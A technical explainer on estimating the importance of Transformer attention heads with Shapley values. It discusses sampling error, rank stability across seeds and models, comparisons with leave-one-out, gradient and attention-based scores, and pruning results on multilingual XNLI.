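Suppose the Shapley values of two heads differ by 0.002, each head's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. After $t$ permutations, each estimate has a standard error of $0.02/\sqrt{t}$, and the difference between them has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The chance of ranking the heads in the wrong order is

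$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.002\sqrt{t}}{0.02\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 100 permutations the standard error of the difference is 0.0028, which is more than the difference itself.

| Permutations | Wrong order, independent errors | Wrong order, opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 31% |
| 250 | 13% | 21% |
| 500 | 6% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 6% |

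The last column is for two heads that do nearly the same job. Whichever head joins first gets the credit, so a permutation that raises one head's estimate lowers the other's. If their errors are exactly opposite, the standard error of the difference is twice that of a single head.

These percentages leave out the error from the choice of test examples, which can easily be larger. Accuracy on 512 examples moves in steps of about 0.002, so the difference between these two heads amounts to one example. On Fekete and Bjerva's 100 sentence pairs per construction, the steps are 0.01, and the same difference is a fifth of a pair. Averaging over permutations gives scores that fall between the steps, but it adds no information about other sentences.

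Suppose each head's Shapley value varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.05, again independently for the two heads. Even with unlimited permutations, the heads would then rank in the wrong order on 26% of evaluation sets of 512 examples and 39% of sets of 100. Reducing the error rate to 1% would take about 6,760 examples. The 0.05 is a guess, but anyone who keeps the results for individual examples can measure the actual standard deviation.

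### Why the top settles before the middle

A head's rank is stable if the gap between its score and those of its neighbours is large compared with the error. The highest and lowest scores tend to be far apart, while most are close to zero. In one plot by Ma and colleagues for BERT and RoBERTa, the Shapley value scale runs from −0.005 to 0.035. If the best head on such a scale scored 0.03 and the next 0.02, estimates from 100 permutations would put them in the wrong order about once in 5,000 runs, under the same assumptions as before.

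Suppose 100 of the 144 heads have values spread evenly between −0.002 and 0.002, so neighbours are only 0.00004 apart. Two neighbours come out in the wrong order 49% of the time with 100 permutations and 48% with 1,000, and it would take about 2.7 million permutations to bring this down to 1%. Nobody needs the exact order of these heads, but they have a large effect on some measures of agreement between two runs.

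The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_h$ is the difference between a head's ranks in the two runs and $n$ is the number of heads. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Every head counts equally, wherever it ranks. If the top 22 and bottom 22 heads keep their places while the middle 100 come out in random order, $\rho$ averages about 0.67, although a researcher looking for the 20 best heads would get the same 20 both times. The opposite can also happen. If the five best heads trade places with those ranked 21 to 25, $\rho$ is 0.992 and the two top fives have no heads in common.

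Top-k overlap, the share of heads that appear among the best $k$ in both runs, would catch that. It ignores the order within the top group, and with $k = 20$ it treats a head that drops from 20th to 21st place the same as one that drops to last. It also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which averages 2.8 heads for two random sets of 20 out of 144.

Agreement in sign matters most to someone who wants to delete harmful heads, but it doesn't show that the ranking is stable. Held and Yang found that all heads had positive values for English part-of-speech tagging, so two runs with that result would agree on every sign even if their rankings were unrelated. A head with a value close to zero can also change sign while moving only a few places in the ranking.

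### Repeated runs on attention heads

Ma and colleagues tested sampling size and random seeds on BERT. They froze the encoder, trained a shallow classifier on it to detect stereotypical sentences, and estimated each head's Shapley value by permutation sampling, without truncation. Rankings from three random seeds, each with 250 permutations, had Spearman correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 on all three datasets. On one dataset, StereoSet, they also compared runs with 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 permutations, and each pair had a correlation between 0.96 and 0.98. They chose 250 permutations for their other experiments. They published figures only for BERT but write that the tests on their other models gave similar findings.

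Correlations this high still leave room for a lot of movement. Rearranging the formula for $\rho$ gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in a head's rank:

$$d_{\text{typical}} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}}$$

With 144 heads, a correlation of 0.96 means that a head typically moves 12 places in the ranking. The table applies the same conversion to Ma and colleagues' other comparisons. Some of their models do not have 144 heads, so the last column gives only a rough sense of scale for the comparison between datasets.

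| What differs between the two rankings | Spearman correlation | Typical move among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling size, 250 to 1,000 permutations | 0.96 to 0.98 | 8 to 12 places |
| Random seed, 250 permutations | 0.96 to 0.97 | 10 to 12 places |
| Encoder frozen or trained | 0.35 to 0.69 | 33 to 47 places |
| Stereotype dataset | 0.10 to 0.42 | 45 to 56 places |
| Everything (unrelated rankings) | 0 | 59 places |

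The seed test also gives a rough estimate of how closely runs at other sampling sizes would agree. If scores and errors are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 means that 3% to 4% of the variance in the estimated scores is noise. With the same noise per permutation, the correlation would be about 0.92 at 100 permutations and 0.99 at 1,000. The runs with 750 and 1,000 permutations should then have correlated at about 0.99, slightly above the highest figure reported for any pair. The shortfall could easily come from the approximation, but it could also come from variation between runs that more permutations wouldn't reduce, such as differences in classifier training. Ma and colleagues do not state whether the seed also controlled classifier training, or whether their runs at different sampling sizes used separate permutations.

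Ma and colleagues attribute the low correlations between datasets to differences in sampling and to many heads doing similar things. Sampling cannot be the main reason, because repeated runs on the same dataset agreed closely. The classifier, labels and sentences all change with the dataset. The sentences alone might account for a good part of the difference, since one of the four datasets has only 790 of them. Drawing several evaluation sets from the same dataset would have shown how much, but they report no such test. They found that rankings from one dataset could guide pruning on another, so the same heads may be dispensable across datasets even where the full order differs.

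The evidence from Held and Yang is weaker. Their three runs agreed on which heads had negative values, but their stopping rule is designed to secure this agreement in sign. They report no rank correlation between the runs, and they do not say whether the runs used the same fine-tuned model or how many languages they covered. If the check covered only one language, the agreement is weak evidence of stability, because two repeat runs that each had only a 50% chance of finding the original set of negative heads would both find it a quarter of the time.

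The comparison of languages is indirect evidence that the permutation noise was small. The values were estimated separately for each language and were strongly correlated between all the languages except Swahili. Large errors would have lowered those correlations. But the test sentences were translations of one another, so the comparison can't show how a different set of sentences would have changed the values.

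*ShapLoRA* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stability for a related score on a much larger model, LLaMA-3 8B. The score applies to components of a LoRA update rather than to attention heads. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its existing ones, and the separate components of those additions are called "ranks". A rank's score is the average sensitivity of the loss to its parameters while random sets of the other ranks are off. The score is only inspired by the Shapley value, and because it is a magnitude, it doesn't show whether a rank helps or harms the model.

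With only 90 random maskings per component, rankings from three random seeds had pairwise Spearman correlations of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.99. Part of this agreement may come from large differences between types of matrix, since Zhao and colleagues pruned many components from the query and key matrices but few from the value matrices. Two rankings can share that broad division but order the components within each type differently. The same could happen with heads if some layers score much higher than others, so computing the correlation within layers would also be useful.

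Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of maskings and measured accuracy after pruning half the components and retraining the rest.

| Maskings | BoolQ | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 57.6 |
| 90 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 58.7 |
| 900 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 58.8 |

The three columns show the percentage of correct answers on question-answering tests. Increasing the number of maskings from 18 to 90 raised scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and increasing it further to 900 made almost no difference. To prune half the components, a ranking only has to place each one in the correct half, which takes much less sampling than finding the order of two particular components.

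### Training the model again

Differences between models look much larger than sampling error, and more sampling cannot remove them. The nearest evidence for heads comes from Ma and colleagues, who compared a frozen encoder with one they trained together with the classifier and found correlations of 0.35 to 0.69. A proper test would fine-tune the same pretrained model several times, changing only the seed. I expect that test to show higher correlations, because a new seed is a smaller change than a new training method, but neither Ma and colleagues nor Held and Yang report one.

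Prasanna and colleagues found in 2020 that many different subnetworks of a large model can reach the same performance once trained, which Held and Yang cite as a reason for caution.

Retraining can change a ranking when two players are interchangeable, as work on input features shows. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied rankings of features such as income and debt in a credit model. When two features are strongly correlated, one trained model may rely mainly on the first and another, equally accurate, mainly on the second. Retraining with a new seed can then reverse their order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They also prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining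 and free of ties.

Heads are not input features, and this result gives no figure for how often they swap. Still, heads with overlapping jobs could behave in the same way if fine-tuning strengthens one of them in one run and another in the next. The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to average the scores over several trained models and accept ties. They give a formula for the number of models:

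$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between two players' scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. The constant is $1.645^2$, which corresponds to a 5% chance of the wrong order. If two heads' scores differ by 0.005 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.01, the formula gives 11 fine-tuned models.

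### Models with different pretraining seeds

Averaging by position makes sense for models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because each head starts with the same weights. It makes little sense for models pretrained separately, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the layer's output. Even if two separately pretrained models each have a head that does the same job in the same 12-head layer, those heads have only a 1 in 12 chance of having the same number.

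In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) pretrained a small Transformer with 128 heads six times, on children's stories mixed with a task of retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads. In one model, removing four first-layer heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. A list of that model's important heads would therefore not identify the important heads in the other five. However, head numbering is arbitrary, so the result does not show whether the six models use different methods or the same method in different heads.

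Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoid the numbering problem by matching heads on what they attend to. They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models, which process text from left to right. The variants with 2, 4 or 8 layers had 50 training runs each, and those with 12 layers had 5. For each head $h$ in a reference model $m$, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other model:

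$$S_h = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\big)$$

$A_h^m(p)$ is the head's table of attention weights on prompt $p$, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $M$ is the number of models. A score of 1 means every other model has a head with the same attention pattern.

The middle layers were the least stable. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, stability was lowest between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Longer prompts reduced stability. Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, improved stability in the deeper models and barely changed how well they predicted text.

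Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can have a fairly high similarity, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more. This makes a close match easier to find in those layers and may explain part of the lower scores in the middle layers. Two heads with the same attention pattern can still pass on different information. The study did not measure Shapley values. It also included no encoders, so its results for particular layers may not apply to BERT.

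It does make claims about individual middle-layer heads look less general. The head in XLM-R that helped with Swahili and harmed 14 other languages was in layer 6 of 12, and another pretraining run might not produce a similar head.

Ma and colleagues tested three BERT models with different pretraining seeds without estimating new Shapley values for them. They took the ranking from the standard BERT model, pruned the heads at the same positions in the other three, and found similar changes in stereotyping and language-modelling scores. Since the positions of heads within a layer are arbitrary, the most likely explanation is that the number of heads removed from each layer mattered more than which heads they were. The top-ranked heads were mostly in the upper layers. Pruning random heads from the same layers would have tested this explanation.

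### What to repeat and what to report

A researcher can check two of the four sources of variation with no more model runs than the original estimate requires, but checking the other two requires more models.

1. **Set the sampling size from the smallest difference that matters.** For a 5% chance of ordering two heads wrongly, with independent errors, the number of permutations is $2.71 \times 2\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. A difference of 0.002 with $\sigma = 0.02$ needs about 540. Heads with overlapping jobs may need twice as many.
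2. **Split the permutations into two halves and rank the heads from each.** If the halves have a correlation of $r$, two full runs should have a correlation of about $2r/(1+r)$. With paired sampling, each permutation and its reverse belong in the same half.
3. **Save whether the model answered each example correctly in each coalition.** Resampling the examples with replacement and recalculating the scores then shows how much the ranking depends on them. For 100 permutations and 512 examples, these records take up less than a megabyte.
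4. **Fine-tune from at least five seeds and estimate the values for each model.** Five is the minimum that Caraker and colleagues set for their test of whether two scores differ reliably across models. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, and treats the order as unstable if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96.
5. **For a claim about BERT in general, repeat the estimate on separately pretrained models.** Compare the total value of each layer, or match the heads by their attention patterns before comparing their scores.

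Published results should include the sampling size, the evaluation-set size, any truncation and what each seed controlled. Each head's score needs a standard error, and heads whose order is unclear are better listed as tied. Spearman's correlation should appear alongside top-k overlap if the ranking is used to list important heads, or alongside agreement in sign if it is used to list harmful ones. If only the permutations varied between runs, the ranking describes only one trained model on one set of examples.

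## How does the Shapley value differ from simpler measures of head importance?

The Shapley value averages a head's effect over coalitions of every size. Simpler measures use only the full model or only its attention weights. They take much less computation and are the right choice for some questions. But if two heads can replace each other, a measure based on the full model may score both at zero.

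### Removing one head at a time

The leave-one-out score compares the full model with the model missing one head:

$$\text{LOO}_h = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{h\})$$

Removing one head at a time from BERT takes 145 evaluations, one with every head on and one with each of the 144 heads removed. That is about 1% of the 14,400 evaluations needed to estimate Shapley values from 100 random orders of the heads. The scores also have no sampling error from the choice of coalitions, because they depend only on these 145 evaluations.

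In the three-head game, the leave-one-out score is 0 for each of the duplicate heads $a$ and $b$, and −0.04 for $c$, which interferes with them. The scores add up to −0.04, although the three heads together raise accuracy by 0.16.

Michel and colleagues found signs of the same redundancy in trained models. They removed each of the 96 heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. Only 8 removals had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, and half of those improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 points from a score of 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. In BERT, they could cut any one layer down to its best head, removing 11 heads at once, without a significant change in accuracy. Yet accuracy fell sharply once they had removed more than about 40% of the heads across the whole model, so removing heads one at a time barely reveals how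 much they matter together.

The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are closely related. Suppose every head joins at a random time between 0 and 1. When head $h$ joins at time $t$, each of the others is already present with probability $t$. If $D_h(t)$ is the average amount that $h$ adds at that moment, then

$$\varphi_h = \int_0^1 D_h(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{LOO}_h = D_h(1)$$

For head $a$ in the game, $D_a(t) = 0.20(1-t)^2 + 0.16\,t(1-t)$. This falls from 0.20, when $a$ is alone, to 0, when all the other heads are present. Its average over $t$ from 0 to 1 is 0.093. If a head added the same amount to every coalition, its two scores would be equal.

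The leave-one-out score is the right measure of the effect of deleting one head from a working model, because it is exact on the test examples. Neither the leave-one-out scores nor the Shapley values add up to the effect of deleting $a$ and $b$ together. The true loss is 0.16, but the leave-one-out scores sum to 0 and the Shapley values sum to 0.187.

Repeating the measurement after each deletion partly solves the problem. Once $a$ is removed, the leave-one-out score of $b$ rises from 0 to 0.16. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, argue that any score computed only once becomes outdated as heads are removed, and they recalculate a gradient-based score after every removal. Doing this with leave-one-out scores until no heads remain would take about 10,440 evaluations for BERT, which is still less than sampling 100 random orders would take. This gives an order of deletion, in which one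 of two duplicate heads is removed early and the other may remain until the end, but it does not measure how much credit each head deserves.

### The gradient score

Michel and colleagues proposed a cheaper score, which measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial G_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

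Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the gate moves away from 1. The second form follows from the chain rule and lets us score every head with one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring all 144 heads takes about as much computation as three evaluations of $V$ on the same examples.

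If the loss changed linearly as a head's gate closed, the average derivative without the absolute value would give the effect on the loss of removing the head. Michel and colleagues took absolute values because large positive and negative effects on different examples would otherwise cancel, but this discards the sign, which shows whether a head helps or harms. For example, a helpful head with a derivative of −0.1 on every example scores 0.1. So do a harmful head with +0.1 on every example and a head with −0.1 on half the examples and +0.1 on the rest.

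This is largely why Held and Yang chose Shapley values. But the gradient has a sign, and only taking the absolute value removes it. A researcher can record the signed average in the same pass, with almost no extra computation, and check whether the heads with the largest scores help or harm.

More fundamentally, a gradient describes only small changes around the full model. If later layers need one unit of some signal and two heads supply one unit each, closing either gate slightly has no effect, so both heads score zero. The three-head game has no accuracies for half-open gates, but if we treat a half-open gate as one that is open half the time, the natural choice, the derivatives at the full model equal the leave-one-out scores. Their absolute values are 0, 0 and 0.04, so the harmful head ranks first.

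A gradient-based score can also miss a head's effect when the model is almost certain of the right answer, because the gradient of the loss is then close to zero for every head, even one whose removal would change the answer. The usual normalisation affects the ranking too. Michel and colleagues divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer, so the top head in an unimportant layer can outrank an average head in an important one.

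*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) measures head importance in BERT over a wider range of changes. It scales all of a layer's attention weights from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the weights. This gives every link between two tokens a score, and a head's importance is its highest link score, averaged over examples. Because all the heads in the layer are scaled together, the average includes states in which redundant heads can't compensate for each other. However, the method doesn't scale the other layers, and the importance measure ignores all but a head's highest-scoring link.

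The original score is still used. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) recalculates it at each pass through the training data to track how heads develop in Transformers that process tables.

### Learned gates and relevance propagation

Training can also choose the heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put a random gate on each head of a translation model's encoder and let the model learn how likely each gate is to be closed. They trained it on

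$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(G_h = 0)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary translation loss, and the second adds a penalty for every head that may be open. Raising $\lambda$ closes more gates. Almost every gate ends up fully open or fully closed, so the result is a set of heads rather than a score for each. Repeating the training with different values of $\lambda$ can give a rough ranking.

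The drawback is the extra training, which also changes what the method measures, because the surviving heads can learn to do what the removed heads did. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, so that it could not learn these functions instead.

In the three-head game, if the heads do not adapt, any penalty between 0 and 0.20 per open head makes it best to keep one of the duplicates, $a$ or $b$, and close the other two heads. The game does not determine which duplicate is kept. A closed gate therefore shows that the retrained model can do without the head, but not whether the head was useful before retraining.

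Voita and colleagues also used layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts with the model's score for the word it ranks highest and passes it back through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. In the basic form of the rule,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into neuron $j$ of the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that has already reached $j$. A head's relevance comes from the neurons in its output. The cost is similar to that of the gradient score. Like Shapley values, the shares divide up a total, but the total here is the model's support for its own prediction. A head that pushes strongly towards a wrong word can have high relevance, whereas a Shapley value based on accuracy would count that against it.

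### Scores from attention weights

The cheapest measures need only a forward pass and no intervention. Voita and colleagues define a head's confidence as its average maximum attention weight:

$$C_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j a_{ij}$$

A head that usually puts nearly all its weight on a single token has a confidence close to 1. Attention entropy, the measure that Guo and Sheridan compare with their own, uses all the weights instead of the largest one:

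$$E_h = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

Low entropy means focused attention. Using either score to rank heads assumes that focused heads matter more.

Other scores measure how well a head's attention matches grammatical relations. For each head, Voita and colleagues counted how often its largest attention weight linked two words in a given relation, such as a verb and its subject. They compared the result with a baseline that always picks the most common relative position. In an English–Russian model trained on subtitles, the best head linked the verb to its subject 77% of the time, against 45% for the baseline. In a model trained on another set of translations, the figures were 45% and 35%.

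Scores based on attention weights, such as confidence, show where a head takes information from, but not what it passes on or whether later layers use it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, note that the highest weights in BERT and RoBERTa often fall on separator tokens and punctuation. A head that always attends to a separator could have almost perfect confidence and contribute nothing. Voita and colleagues left the end-of-sentence symbol out of their confidence calculation.

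A head can also have a large effect even when its attention maps look unremarkable. Held and Yang saw no obvious pattern in the attention maps of the XLM-R head that helped only with Swahili.

### What each measure is for

The table applies the measures to the three-head game. It omits relevance and attention scores because they depend on a network's internal values, which the game does not have. The gradient row uses the assumption about half-open gates described above.

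| Measure | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | What does the working model lose without this head? |
| Gradient score | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | How sensitive is the model to a small change in this head? |
| Learned gates | one of $a$ and $b$ stays | one of $a$ and $b$ stays | closed | Which small set of heads is enough? |
| Head alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | What can this head do without the others? |
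| Largest contribution | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | What is the most this head adds to any coalition? |
| Shapley value | 0.093 | 0.093 | −0.027 | What is this head's share of the total? |

In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) propose scoring each input feature by its largest contribution. They object that Shapley values also treat duplicates badly. In their example, an outcome depends on one essential feature and on at least one of two others. The essential feature has a Shapley value of 0.65 and the others have 0.15 each. After they add three exact copies of the essential feature, its value drops to 0.15 and the other two rise to 0.18 each. A scientist using these values to look for the causes of a disease would then rank the essential feature last, only because the data contain several measurements of it.

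The objection applies to heads if the aim is to find every head that can perform a task. Interchangeable heads split the credit under the Shapley value, whereas scoring each head by its largest contribution would give each of them full credit. But Catav and colleagues assume that adding a feature never lowers performance, and adding a head can. In the game, their score for $c$ is 0, so the score cannot distinguish a harmful head from a useless one.

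### How far the rankings agree

Few papers report correlations between different head rankings for encoders. Held and Yang compare Shapley values with gradient scores by pruning rather than by correlating the two rankings.

Ma, Wang and colleagues ranked the 144 heads in each of BERT and RoBERTa in four ways for each of five relations, such as subject and object. They used attention weights, the size of the attention-weighted vectors, and the change in each of these after masking a word. They call the masking methods leave-one-out, although these leave out words, not heads. Before any correction for frequent word pairs, the Spearman correlations between the methods were always below 0.38 for BERT and 0.49 for RoBERTa. With 144 heads, a correlation of 0.38 means that a head typically moves 46 places between two rankings, compared with 59 for unrelated rankings. Since all four methods rely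 on attention, rankings based on removing heads could easily differ from them by as much.

Voita and colleagues write that relevance and confidence agreed "to a reasonable extent", but give no correlation coefficient. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence and tended to point to the rarest word in a sentence. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites earlier work on input words, rather than heads, in which attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out rankings.

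The same measure also gives somewhat different results on different data. When Michel and colleagues removed individual heads, the effects on two test sets for the same task had correlations above 0.5. A correlation between two measures computed on different data would therefore reflect differences between the datasets as well as between the measures.

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) tested importance scores by removing the heads ranked highest. It used a combined score, and each of that score's two components alone, to choose the six most important heads for a classifier's correct positive predictions and another six for its correct negative ones. Removing each set of six lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.007 to 0.015 from about 0.91. For positive predictions, the most damaging set to remove was the one chosen with the combined score, but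 for negative predictions it was the one chosen with a single component. The paper suggests that other heads may compensate for those removed, but does not test this.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) correlates gradients with the change in accuracy after forcing a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen link. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the intervention also takes attention away from other words that the head may need. For interventions that raised accuracy, one loss function gave the best agreement in most of the settings tested, so the comparison between gradients and interventions depends on the choice of loss.

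The missing comparison for encoders would add about 1% to the computation in a study that has already evaluated 100 random orders, because leave-one-out scores need at most 145 more evaluations. The study could then report how closely the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings agree. Heads with high Shapley values but leave-one-out scores near zero would be good candidates for duplicates.

### Masked-loss scores in 2026

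In larger models, researchers still often remove one head at a time. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, score each head by the rise in loss when they mask it:

$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^{\text{mask}(h)}(x), y) - \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the full model, $x$ is a problem and $y$ is its answer. This is a signed leave-one-out score that uses loss instead of accuracy. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with 128 problems from each of three reasoning tests. To limit the influence of extreme examples, they split the problems into three groups and took the median. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so scoring them all takes about 390,000 passes through the model, one for each head and problem. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders would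 take about 39 million.

In both models, fewer than 20% of heads had high scores. Sheth and colleagues rescaled the scores to between 1 and 10, multiplied them by the sizes of individual weights, and removed the weights with the lowest products. They compared this with Wanda, which combines the size of each weight with the size of its inputs. The table shows Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions).

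| Weights removed | GSM8K, Wanda | GSM8K, masked loss | ARC, Wanda | ARC, masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| 10% | 59.5 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| 20% | 72.1 | 65.4 | 43.9 | 70.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 30.1 |

The scores seem to help on ARC, but the GSM8K results are erratic. Wanda's accuracy is 12.6 points higher with 20% of weights removed than with 10%, so differences of that size may have little to do with how well a method identifies important heads. On Mistral, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other at both 10% and 20% removal.

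*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows how much such scores depend on which part of the output they measure. The study covers four Qwen models, with 336 or 784 heads, that write out their reasoning before answering. Mishra replaced each head's output with its average and measured the rise in loss. When the loss covered only the final answer, it was almost zero in the full model, because the model only had to copy the answer from its reasoning. Head rankings based on this loss had correlations of only 0.120 to 0.347 with rankings based on the reasoning. When the model had to predict the answer without the reasoning in its input, the correlations were −0.008 to 0.119.

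In the two models with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning about 12% to 13% of heads by their answer-only scores left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning the same number by their reasoning scores. The results for the two larger models were too variable to support a conclusion. Mishra finds that Sheth and colleagues did not use the faulty answer-only target. A Shapley value would have the same problem if its characteristic function $V$ used the answer-only loss, because averaging over coalitions does not correct a poor choice of $V$.

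Mishra also found that the effects of removing single units do not add up to the effect of removing them together, but the units were feed-forward neurons, not heads. Removing a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss for 45 of 50 groups, while the sum of the neurons' separate effects was negative for all 50. Mishra attributes this to cancellation, but measurement error may also play a part, because the typical effect of one neuron was smaller than the rounding error. Heads are much larger, and Mishra considers their individual effects measurable.

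In one of the smaller models, removing a single head cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this preliminary test, partly because removing a randomly chosen early head from a larger model lowered accuracy by 45 points. Still, the drop is much larger than in BERT, where removing any one head usually changes little.

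## Does pruning by Shapley value work better than pruning by other scores?

Pruning by Shapley value usually worked better than pruning by gradient score in Held and Yang's experiments, often by a point of accuracy or less. They removed only the heads with negative Shapley values from a multilingual encoder and compared the result with removing the same number of heads by gradient score or at random. Their evidence comes from one type of model and two tasks.

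### Interference between languages

Once a multilingual model of fixed size covers more than a certain number of languages, adding further languages makes it worse at all of them, an effect called interference. A common explanation is that the languages compete for limited parameters, and the usual remedy is to add parameters. Held and Yang doubted this explanation because other work had shown that these models have far more parameters than they need. They proposed that some parts of the model specialise in the patterns of particular languages and add noise when the model processes others. If that is right, removing those parts should raise accuracy without retraining.

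Interference itself is well documented. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small two-layer encoders on each of 83 languages and on every pair of them. They measured how much language $B$ harms language $A$ by comparing the losses on $A$:

$$I_{A,B} = \frac{L_A - L_{A,B}}{L_A}$$

$L_A$ is the loss of the model trained on $A$ alone, and $L_{A,B}$ is the loss of the model trained on both. Negative scores mean interference, and every score was negative except one, for Bosnian, which gained slightly from Croatian. Two languages often affected each other unequally. Languages with the same script interfered less, but being in the same family made no clear difference. Low-resource languages tended to both suffer and cause more interference. However, every model trained for the same number of steps, so less training on each language may explain some of the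 drop in performance. The study also doesn't show which parts of a model cause the interference.

### How the pruning experiment worked

Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R base on English data only, once for XNLI and once for part-of-speech tagging. They tested 15 languages on XNLI, using translations of the same set of about 5,000 sentence pairs. The tagging data covered 13 of these languages, with unrelated sentences in each language and test sets of about 500 to 22,400 sentences.

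For each language, they estimated the Shapley values from accuracy on 512 development examples, using the truncated estimator described earlier. They then removed every head whose value was negative with high confidence and measured accuracy on the separate test set. They changed no weights, so each language's adapted model differs from the original only in its 144 gate settings.

The two baselines each removed as many heads as the Shapley method had removed for that language. One removed heads at random, with results averaged over ten draws. The other removed the heads with the lowest gradient scores, meaning those whose gates had the least effect on the loss.

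The model learned each task from English alone, but choosing which heads to prune for a language took 512 labelled examples in that language. The experiment does not compare pruning with further fine-tuning on those examples.

### Results on XNLI

The last column of the table gives the results when Held and Yang used the English Shapley values to prune the model for every language. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

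| Language | Heads removed | Unpruned | Random | Gradient | Shapley | Shapley, English values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 6 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Bulgarian | 6 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| German | 5 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Greek | 4 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Spanish | 5 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
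| French | 5 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Hindi | 7 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Russian | 5 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Thai | 7 | 70.6 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Turkish | 5 | 71.9 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| Urdu | 6 | 65.9 | 61.6 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
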